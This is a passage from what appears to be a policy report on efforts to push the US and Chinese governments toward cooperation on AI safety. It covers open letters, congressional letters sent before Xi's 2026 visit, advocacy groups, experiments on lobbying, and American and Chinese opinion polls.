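| Progressive groups' letter | July 2021 | Over 40 groups | None; American groups | Biden and Congress | US: put climate cooperation first | None known |
| Pause letter | March 2023 | About 1,000, later over 30,000 | A few academics | AI laboratories | Impose a moratorium if laboratories won't pause | Some European legislators backed its core message |
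| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Over 350 at first | Include Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi | None | Nothing specific | Sunak replied; von der Leyen quoted it |
| The Elders' letter | February 2024 | 2,672 | None among the best-known names | World leaders | Relaunch arms control talks; govern AI | None known |
| Red lines call | September 2025 | Over 200 at first | A few academics | Governments | Agree enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | US rejected global AI governance in general |
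| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | About 1,000, later 134,015 | Include Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin | None | Prohibit superintelligence for now | None known |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | 1,134, later over 1,200 | No Chinese company named | US government | US: support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI | None directly; both governments later rejected a slowdown |

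In September 2026, company chiefs appealed for an AI slowdown. Trump dismissed the idea, and China's Foreign Ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Neither was responding to the July petition.

### Research on the effects

Researchers have studied the public's reaction to scientists' advocacy more than governments' reactions. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans posts by a fictional climate scientist, some of which only reported findings while others recommended policies. Readers found him about equally credible in every case except when he called for more nuclear power stations, when they found him less so. Scientists can evidently ask for action without losing credibility, but recommending an unpopular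 or divisive remedy may reduce it.

Taking sides between political parties is riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. In an experiment reported in *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise during COVID-19*, Floyd Zhang (2023) told some Americans about the endorsement but not others. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted the journal much less, and it changed hardly anyone's view of the candidates. Although an open letter on China is not an election endorsement, the result supports finding signatories from both parties, especially when the letter criticises a sitting president.

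Some critics of the AI statements feared that talk of extinction would distract people from present harms such as biased software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with more than 10,000 participants in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. Participants who were shown headlines about catastrophic risk became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. Most people encounter open letters in roughly this way, through news headlines, but the experiment measured opinions soon after reading and did not measure whether anyone acted on them.

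A signature is also limited evidence of what the signatory believes. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories of the pause letter for *Why They're Worried* and found that many were more concerned about companies racing to release AI without scrutiny than about human extinction. They had signed because the letter was the available way to object.

Effects on news coverage and policy are harder to isolate. OpenAI released GPT-4 eight days before the pause letter, and the Hugging Face disclosure came a week before *Pacing the Frontier*. Drafters choose such moments because journalists are already interested, so the event alone could have caused a later rise in coverage. Researchers can show a letter to one group of people and withhold it from another, but they can't run that experiment on presidents.

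### Objections and replies

The most common criticism of open letters is that no one has to follow them. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) asserts that none of the earlier AI appeals "has made the slightest difference". This is correct in the sense that no leading developer stopped work because of a letter. It overlooks von der Leyen's speech and the European legislators, though neither bound anyone in Washington or Beijing. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* adds that it was hopeless to petition an administration hostile to international cooperation, and that the time to intervene was before companies had invested billions of dollars. It also says that repeated security failures might lead to real action. Officials would then need proposals quickly, and could look to a published text signed by respected people.

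Critics also suspect the motives of signatories who work in the industry. Musk had incorporated his AI company, xAI, less than two weeks before the pause letter appeared. Warnings about powerful AI can also serve as advertising, and Fortune (2025) observes that developers sometimes exaggerate what their products can do. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, within days of backing *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI joined an industry letter, promoted by Nvidia's chief executive, in favour of open-weight models. The two positions are in tension, because nobody can recall such models, and the pace of AI will be harder to control as they become more capable.

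The best reply is that a coordinated slowdown would also cost the signatories money, since many employees of AI companies own shares whose value depends on rapid progress. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. The financial argument defends the employees better than it defends their employers, because a limit on everyone could benefit a company that was already ahead.

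Chinese officials regard calls for a slowdown as an attempt by the United States "to assert its technological dominance", according to Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, whom CBS News interviewed for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. A petition from American laboratories to the American government is unlikely to remove this suspicion. Tech Policy Press noted that most signatories of another AI letter that July were also at American and European institutions. That letter appeared while China was preparing its own global conference in Shanghai. Chinese academics have signed several of the broader statements, but they don't decide what Chinese companies build.

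The complaint about vagueness is the hardest to answer. A government could meet the request in *Pacing the Frontier* by funding a conference. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, accuses the drafters of "softpedaling" a danger to everyone's life. He objects to phrases such as "emerging risks", which readers can take to mean today's security failures while signatories mean human extinction. Mowshowitz concedes that the ambiguity is deliberate but defends it as necessary to get people to sign. That defence works if the drafters wanted to show how many insiders are worried, but if they wanted a particular policy, the vague wording made it easy for officials to agree with them and do very little.

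## Pressure through Congress

Members of Congress can hold hearings, withhold money and pass laws, so an advocate who persuades one of them may gain more than a letter, which officials can ignore as easily as anyone else's. But members can influence diplomacy only through the president, who decides whom to talk to and what to discuss.

### From a constituent's message to the White House

A message to Congress usually reaches a junior staffer first. The office logs it by subject, sends a standard reply and gives the member a count of the messages received. An aide who covers foreign policy, often along with several other subjects, then judges whether the issue deserves the member's time. Advocacy groups try to brief that aide directly.

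The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, published surveys in 2017 in which 94 per cent of staff said a constituent's visit would have some or a lot of influence on an undecided member. The figure for a personally written email was 92 per cent, and staff rated identical form emails much lower. These figures are self-reported, and few staff would admit that their office ignores voters.

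A member who takes up an issue can easily ask about it at a hearing. In June 2025 Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who later joined the April 2026 visit to Shanghai, testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, told him his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. Seth Moulton, also a Democrat, suggested an agreement modelled on the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI.

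This is good evidence that a lobbyist's argument reached a member, because Tokuda credited it to him. But neither she nor Moulton signed the House Democrats' letter on talks with China 15 months later. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had asked at the hearing about AI that automates AI research. In July 2026 he and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced a bill to make developers keep a way of shutting their systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill does not address diplomacy.

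Letters take more work than questions because one office has to write and circulate a draft, and others have to decide whether to sign it. Gold (2026), in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*, reported that on 14 September 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari was seeking signatures from fellow Democrats on a letter asking President Trump to lead an international effort on rules for AI. Four days later she signed a different letter, about China.

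A resignation was the immediate cause of that month's activity. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The next day, Senator Chris Van Hollen called for urgent talks with China on AI safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. LaCasse (2026) cites a report that the resignation was also the main reason for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. Years of briefings may have made congressional offices quicker to respond, but the order of events suggests that Coxon's resignation had more influence than any lobbying group.

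The last step, from Congress to the administration, is the weakest, because the administration doesn't have to answer a congressional letter, let alone act on it. In 2017 the Justice Department advised that individual members can only request information, and that the authority to demand it belongs to a chamber of Congress, or a committee or chairman acting for it. Democrats were in the minority in both chambers in September 2026, so those who wrote to the administration about China couldn't subpoena it if it failed to reply.

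### Three letters before Xi's visit

Xi Jinping was due in Washington on 24 September. On 14 September, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). Three groups of legislators nevertheless asked his administration to discuss AI safety with China.

| | House Democrats | Senate Democrats | Problem Solvers Caucus |
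|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 18 September | 23 September | 24 September |
| Signatories | 29 Democrats, led by Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs | 17 Democrats, led by Van Hollen | Tom Suozzi (Democrat), Brian Fitzpatrick (Republican) and their AI working group |
| Addressee | Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Trump | Trump |
| Main demands | Shared standards and red lines; an incident channel; action on the spread of advanced AI to third parties; talks between researchers | A formal agreement on developing, testing and using frontier AI; human control of autonomous systems; verification; a possible mutual pause | Coordination with China on testing and incident reporting; clear consequences for AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure |
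| Tone | Practical | Urgent and ambitious | Cooperative, but firm about American security and leadership |
| Known reply | None | None at first | None |

The House Democrats wrote to the two officials best placed to run the talks and made modest requests. In the excerpt printed in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), they call for a "focused and practical" dialogue. They name deadly pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure as shared dangers, and complain that the two countries have no reliable way to inform each other of risks. The letter had 29 signers, and it gained standing because Meeks was the senior Democrat on the committee and Bera the senior Democrat on its East Asia panel.

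Van Hollen's group asked for much more. The Indian news agency IANS reports that the senators considered existing safeguards in both countries inadequate. Testing before release was voluntary in the United States, and they were unsure how consistently China applied its own rules on testing and registration. They wanted Congress to keep working on domestic safeguards without waiting for a deal. They pointed out that Washington and Moscow had agreed on ways to verify nuclear arms treaties despite their differences, and called for similar technical work on AI.

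Their most controversial proposal was for both sides to agree to slow, and possibly pause, development of the most advanced systems. Trump had ruled out such restraint at the United Nations the day before, according to the Greek article *Politico* on enikos.gr, which is based on an exclusive by the American outlet of that name. Not every signatory emphasised the pause. The announcement from Senator Maria Cantwell's side, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, leads with guardrails and global standards. Members can sign a letter that proposes a pause and still emphasise its more cautious proposals to their voters.

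The 17 senators were only about a third of the Democratic caucus. Bernie Sanders was not among them. Ten days earlier, he had gone further by calling for a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*.

Only the letter from the Problem Solvers Caucus, a bipartisan House group, had a Republican's name on it. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) asked for coordination but also demanded consequences for anyone who used AI to attack American infrastructure, and argued that the United States could protect its security and set the rules at the same time. Republicans can defend that position at home more easily than a mutual pause. But the caucus sent the letter on the day Trump and Xi met, by which time officials had presumably finished most of their preparations.

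More Republicans were willing to sign when the subject was American law. On 15 September ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked their leaders to take up bills on AI oversight immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Five of the seven Democrats had also signed the letter to Rubio and Bessent, but none of the three Republicans had. The Democrats may not have invited them. Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled a day of votes that week, and the House left early for the election campaign.

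None of the three letters can have put AI on the summit's agenda. Van Hollen and his colleagues open theirs by citing press reports that the administration already planned to discuss AI with China. Bessent had also told CNBC in May that the two countries would discuss keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, Semafor reported. The House Democrats asked Bessent for an incident channel on 18 September, and two days later he proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents after meeting the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. But he had probably settled on the idea before he saw the letter, because two days is very little time to design an offer to a foreign government.

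### The same senators and the chip controls

On the day Van Hollen sent his letter, the Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, held a news conference to demand that Trump keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Elizabeth Warren, who had also signed the letter, stood beside him. Schumer was promoting two bills, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). One, proposed by Republican Tom Cotton, would have exporters build location tracking into advanced chips and report any that are diverted. The other, written by Republican Pete Ricketts with Schumer and others, would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

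Other signers of the September letter had records similar to Warren's. Catherine Cortez Masto, Ben Ray Luján, Jeff Merkley and Jacky Rosen had joined an October 2025 Schumer letter, published by Senate Democrats, that urged Trump not to bargain away national security when he met Xi. Tim Kaine, Patty Murray and Tammy Duckworth cosponsored a bipartisan resolution in May 2026 that the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) promoted as a tough line on China before the Beijing summit.

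These positions are consistent in principle. Chip controls limit what China can buy, while an agreement would limit what both countries do. But Beijing wanted export controls lifted at the 2024 Geneva talks, so a senator who asks for both a deal and tighter controls is asking Trump to get more from Beijing while offering it less. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that works on AI risk, argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that stronger controls would instead improve Washington's bargaining position if it ever wanted a treaty. That might work if Washington were willing to relax the controls in return, which Schumer opposes.

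The White House answered Schumer's public attack the same day. Its spokesman, Kush Desai, accused Democrats of standing by while the Biden administration let critical technology flow overseas. The White House did not immediately respond when Politico asked about Van Hollen's letter.

Chip control also had much more support in Congress than dialogue did. No bill accompanied the September letters on dialogue. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version of Cotton's chip control bill in March by 42 votes to none, and Republicans had agreed to add both chip bills to the annual defence authorisation act.

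Party politics weakened those letters further. After the Beijing summit in May, ten Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee, including Van Hollen, said that dialogue with China was important and that Trump had failed to use it, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Democrats. An administration that receives both advice and criticism from the same people can easily treat the advice as more criticism. Republicans tend to write in friendlier terms. That same month, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Rubio, Bessent and three other senior officials about the security risks of advanced AI and competition with China. His letter, which Punchbowl News (2026) published, begins by commending them. Such a letter may be better received, but the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026) presents it as a call for strategy and oversight, not for cooperation with Beijing.

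### The groups that lobby on AI risk

Groups that press legislators to act on concerns about AI want different things from China. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023 and has an American branch, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful systems. The treaty would work only if China joined. PauseAI's volunteers protest, write to their representatives and learn how to meet with the representatives' staff. In August 2025 the group persuaded about 60 British parliamentarians to accuse Google DeepMind of breaking a promise on safety testing.

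ControlAI, founded in Britain, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by its director, Andrea Miotti, and co-authors, proposed national bans followed by an international system to enforce them. The group's online tool helps people write to their legislators, and its staff brief politicians in person. They briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and by December 2025 over 100 had signed a public statement backing the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. This is a real result, but the British parliament has no say in what the United States offers China.

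The AI Policy Network is closer to the people who make American policy on China. Beall presents loss of control over AI as a national security problem, which suits a committee set up to compete with Beijing. He also supports a structured dialogue between the two countries. The June 2025 hearing is the network's clearest success on this subject, though it changed what members asked about and not policy.

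Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, works mainly on American regulation and favours keeping advanced chips from China. In May 2026 ARI (2026) sent the White House a plan for reviewing models before release. Under the plan, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would supply the expertise until Congress could create a dedicated agency. After the Hugging Face breach, ARI published the letter of 30 July asking the administration to investigate with independent auditors. ARI (2026) also published a coalition letter of 9 September urging Trump to release the government's confidential framework for reviewing frontier AI.

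These domestic demands could affect diplomacy, because American negotiators would struggle to propose shared testing standards to Beijing while their own government kept its standards secret.

Encode, founded by a high-school student in 2020, has even less to do with US–China cooperation. It has worked mostly on American law, and its best-known success is SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans. After the Hugging Face breach, Public Citizen, an older consumer group, likewise asked Congress for legally enforceable standards on testing and containment.

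Disclosure rules make it hard to say how much anyone spends on lobbying for talks with China. Organisations that employ lobbyists and spend above a set threshold must report their total lobbying spending each quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000, with a list of subjects. They do not have to divide the total between subjects or say which side they took. OpenAI, for example, reported $1.76 million for 2024, but readers cannot tell from that figure which bills it supported or opposed. Federal law also does not require organisations to report what they spend on urging the public to write to Congress, which is most of what PauseAI does and much of what ControlAI does.

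Election spending is easier to see and much larger. In August 2025, investors and executives in the AI industry launched a political committee, Leading the Future, to oppose rules they considered burdensome, with more than $100 million in commitments. Carson and a former Republican congressman, Chris Stewart, set up a rival network, Public First, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its advocacy arm in February 2026. Both sides focused mainly on American regulation, so the candidates they helped elect had no particular obligation to them on diplomacy with China.

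### Does contacting legislators work?

To test whether contacting legislators changes their votes, researchers have chosen at random which ones to contact. In Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill emailed some of New Hampshire's state representatives. On a key vote, those representatives were about 20 percentage points more likely than the others to support the bill. That is a large effect for a few emails, and the estimate is imprecise. Bergan and Richard Cole later ran a similar test in Michigan, in which constituents phoned legislators about a school anti-bullying bill, and found an increase of about 12 points.

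Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether information, rather than pressure, could change legislators' votes. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), they surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals. They sent half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted, which suggests that many had not known what voters thought.

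The main experiment in the US Congress measured access to officials, not votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The prospective attendees had all donated to political campaigns. CREDO told a random subset of the offices that the attendees were local donors, and told the rest only that they were local constituents. Offices made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available in 12.5 per cent of cases when they knew about the donations and in 2.4 per cent when they didn't, so a volunteer from PauseAI should expect to meet a junior aide.

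More recent work is less encouraging. Matthew Camp, Mia Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer reported null effects from four lobbying experiments in two state legislatures (*The Limits of Lobbying: Null Effects from Four Field Experiments*). Contacting legislators seems to work sometimes, but nobody can yet reliably predict when.

The effects on diplomacy are likely to be smaller. A New Hampshire state representative has roughly 3,300 constituents, so a dozen emails stand out, whereas a member of the US House has about 760,000. The state legislators were also about to vote on a particular bill, and many had no firm position on it. Most members of Congress already have a record on China, and they know that an opponent may call them weak for supporting talks.

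The larger problem is that all these experiments measured effects only on legislators. Suppose a campaign contacts 100 members who each have a 10 per cent chance of signing a letter on talks with China, and contact raises that chance by 12 points, as in Michigan. The letter would have about 22 signatures instead of 10. None of the experiments tested whether 12 more signatures would change the president's mind or Xi's.

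### When Congress can do more than ask

Congress has shaped nuclear diplomacy when it used its powers to spend and legislate. In November 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, a Harvard team led by the physicist Ashton Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar on the danger that the country might lose control of its nuclear weapons. The two senators brought colleagues together to hear Carter, and within days the Senate voted 86 to 8 to help fund the securing and dismantling of Soviet weapons. Congress provided $400 million that President George H. W. Bush had not requested.

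This is about the best example of private briefings working, because the senators acted soon after the experts briefed them and the law soon followed. But it also depended on a rival that was collapsing and wanted the money. China is not poor or disorderly, and American money would not buy access to its AI laboratories.

In 1992 Congress went further and overrode President Bush's policy by stopping American nuclear tests for nine months, limiting them after that, and telling the government to work towards a worldwide ban. Bush objected to the provision but signed it because it was part of a spending bill he wanted. Four years later the United States and China both signed the comprehensive test ban treaty. Congress was not solely responsible, since Moscow had already stopped testing and President Clinton chose to extend the American moratorium. But the law changed what the United States was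 doing, which a letter from Congress cannot do.

Legislation on human control of nuclear launch has been more symbolic. In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced a bill to bar funding for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It never became law. The defence act that President Biden signed in December 2024 contains a weaker provision, which makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons must require human action. The provision includes no penalties or inspections.

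Biden and Xi had made their human-control commitment in Lima five weeks earlier. The 2023 bill came before that commitment, but its sponsors meant it to codify a policy the Pentagon had announced in 2022, so it is poor evidence that Congress influenced the commitment. Since 2016, Markey and Lieu have also sought a law to stop a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress declares war, so far without success. That law would limit the president's authority to order a strike, whereas the AI provisions only ensure that a person gives the order.

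Congress has been more effective at preventing contact with China. In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman, added a clause to a spending law that barred NASA and the White House science office from using federal money to work bilaterally with China. Congress has repeatedly renewed the Wolf Amendment and added an exception that requires the agency to consult the FBI and certify to Congress in advance that the work carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology and will not involve officials implicated in human rights abuses.

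The science office matters because its director, Michael Kratsios, helps run Trump's AI policy. The amendment doesn't cover the Treasury or the State Department, so it doesn't stop Bessent or Rubio from discussing AI with China. It also allows multilateral meetings, but it could keep some of the government's technical experts out of two-country talks where they are needed.

President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, tested the ban almost at once by meeting Chinese officials in May 2011. The Justice Department argued that the Constitution did not let Congress use its control of spending to stop the president's chosen representative from conducting diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that Holdren's office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings. No court settled the question, but Congress cut the office's budget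 by about a third the following year, which shows how much pressure a determined committee can apply even when the president claims a constitutional right to ignore the restriction.

A law from 1999, the year of the Cox Report, bars the Pentagon from holding military exchanges that would give the Chinese army "inappropriate exposure" to any of a dozen subjects, including nuclear operations and advanced military technology. Officers could still discuss how to avoid an accident, but they would have to be careful about explaining how American forces use AI. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill that went much further. It would have banned American cooperation with China on AI research, including joint work between scientists on safety, but it did not advance.

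Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Members who could only write letters in September will then be able to call hearings and demand documents, and Meeks would normally become chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee. Passing a law over Trump's objection would be far harder. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. They would therefore need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives.

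Wiblin therefore suggests attaching AI measures to bills that Congress has to pass, as Congress did with the testing moratorium in 1992. The defence act is already a way to pass the chip controls, and it could also fund an incident channel or require reports to Congress on talks with China. An order to negotiate would face the constitutional objection that the Justice Department raised in 2011, but a reporting requirement probably would not.

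## Public opinion on dealing with China over AI

A member of Congress takes less risk in signing a letter about AI talks with Beijing if voters back home agree with it. Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI since 2025, but few about cooperating with China on it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from questions about domestic AI rules, the speed of AI development and other countries in general.

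### Cooperation, a treaty or a slowdown

Between 15 and 18 May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 51 per cent chose coordination and 49 per cent chose independence, which is a tie given the margin of error of 3 points. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence. This is one of the closest poll questions to the subject of cooperation with China, but it was about other countries in general, and some people who would coordinate with Britain or Japan might refuse to do so with China.

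Smetana and colleagues found that many more Americans support arms-control talks with Russia and China. Part of the gap may exist because people think talks commit the United States to very little, while coordinating regulation could mean accepting limits that foreigners helped to write.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives people a briefing and arguments from both sides before asking for their views. Its 2025 briefing said that some experts fear AI could become uncontrollable and that others find these fears exaggerated (Program for Public Consultation, 2025). The program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that 74 per cent of respondents then wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire on targets autonomously, with a UN agency to enforce it. The researchers surveyed 1,202 adults between 30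 July and 7 August 2025, according to CISSM, a research centre at the same university. In an earlier survey of 3,610 registered voters, the program also found support for an international agency to regulate large AI projects.

These results show what people think after hearing both sides, which few voters do. A ban on autonomous weapons is also very different from a limit on frontier AI, since a government could accept the ban and still build the most capable models it can.

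Support for a slower pace is clearer. In a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent said "about right" and 8 per cent said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, October 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

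YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September 2026, days before Xi arrived in Washington. Most wanted AI development to slow down and very few wanted it to stop, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. But most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, which is compatible with a slowdown only if China slows down too.

### Does the race argument persuade people?

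Opponents of a slowdown, including President Trump, argue that it would let China take the lead. From 22 to 28 June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States "to be the world's leader" in developing AI. In the results, published as *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent said extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat, and 22 per cent not too or not at all. Among Republicans, 54 per cent gave one of the top two answers, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. The gap between age groups was wider, with 56 per cent of people over 64 giving one of those answers, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30.

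The public also gives fairly low priority to leading in AI. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

Asking people about goals one at a time doesn't show which they would give up, so some pollsters make them choose. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants America to stay ahead of its rivals in technology, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep its rules on AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", and 9 per cent preferred speed. The question didn't mention a rival country. In March 2026, the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited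 regulation or having strict regulation that might let "countries like China" become the world leader. Only 43 per cent chose limited regulation, and 33 per cent chose strict regulation.

Among respondents who gave an opinion, about 90 per cent chose the cautious answer in the first poll and 57 per cent in the second. The mention of China may not explain this 33-point gap. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News question that also mentioned China and still produced a majority of about four to one for caution. Swartz, a pollster at Change Research, similarly reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

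| Poll | Respondents | Cautious answer | Competing answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Keep safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9%; 11% unsure |
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
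| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Limited regulation of companies is the bigger risk | Strict regulation that might let countries like China lead is the bigger risk | 43% to 33%; 23% unsure |
| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Keep the lead | Majority for stricter rules |

The word "strict" probably explains more of the difference than the word "China". Almost anyone can support a careful approach, which has no obvious downside, but strict government regulation puts off people who distrust the government. Napolitan also let people say they were unsure, and nearly a quarter did. A pollster who offers only two answers will count many of these people as supporters of one side.

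A better test would put both questions to random halves of the same sample, because these polls also differ in their dates and respondents.

None of the four questions covers what most advocates of cooperation propose, which is that both countries accept limits together. All four are about whether America should accept limits while China carries on. Change Research found in March 2025 that most voters wanted both stricter rules at home and slower AI development in China. A mutual pause would offer them both, so these polls may understate support for one. They may also overstate it, because people would have to believe that China was complying.

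The race argument also assumes the United States has a lead to protect, but few Americans think it does. In June 2026, 36 per cent told Pew Research Center that China was more advanced in AI, and 12 per cent that the United States was. A third were not sure. People who think their country is behind might want it to speed up, or might welcome a deal that slowed China down.

### Polls from groups with a cause

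Advocacy groups commission polls to show politicians that voters agree with them. The groups choose the questions and can leave out results they dislike, so their figures need checking against independent polls.

Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute (2025) between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development, which is consistent with the independent polls. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, whereas CBS found hardly any support for stopping AI altogether. The two polls asked about different things, since the institute's questions concerned expert-level and superhuman AI, and respondents give up nothing by supporting a pause on systems that nobody has built yet. The institute published the survey in the same month as its call to prohibit superintelligence.

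*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, reports that support for mandatory safety standards ranged from 59 to 78 per cent, depending on how the pollsters framed the choice. The institute, which favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Because the questions came from one survey, the results show the effect of wording more clearly than the comparison between Gallup and Napolitan does. The institute also made it harder to quote only the highest figure by reporting the whole range. But it recruited people from opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys and may differ from other voters in ways that weighting can't correct.

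Groups on the other side of the argument haven't found overwhelming enthusiasm for a race either. American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants tighter controls on chip exports, surveyed 1,000 Americans with YouGov in early May 2026, and 54 per cent said that winning the AI race was very or somewhat important. In Pew's survey, 77 per cent said it was at least somewhat important for America to lead. The two surveys offered different answer options, but the phrase "winning the AI race" may also have put people off. Gallup's result is also persuasive because its partner had nothing to gain from finding that Americans would accept slower development.

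The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that wants to protect creative workers' copyright from AI companies, commissioned a poll in which guardrails on AI were more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The coalition's members would benefit from guardrails whether or not the United States reached an agreement with China.

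Surveys on China in general find warmer attitudes, but they don't mention AI. The Committee of 100, a group of prominent Chinese Americans, found in June 2025 that most Americans favoured more cooperation on diplomatic issues affecting both countries, according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026). Third Way, a centre-left think tank, found that a majority preferred to cooperate and look for "areas of agreement", up from 32 per cent in 2023, according to *Majority of Americans now want to cooperate with China, poll finds* (2025) from CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster. A legislator could reasonably take these polls as evidence that meeting Chinese officials has become less politically risky, but they provide little evidence of what voters would accept in an AI agreement.

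### Surveys of the Chinese public

Chinese people are far more optimistic about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole.

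People can be optimistic about AI and still want rules for it. Zeng Yi, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, and his colleagues surveyed several hundred people in China about that year's pause letter. More than 90 per cent wanted an ethics and safety framework for large AI models, but far fewer wanted to stop work for six months. The respondents were volunteers, many with a professional interest in the subject, so their answers can't be taken as representative of the Chinese public.

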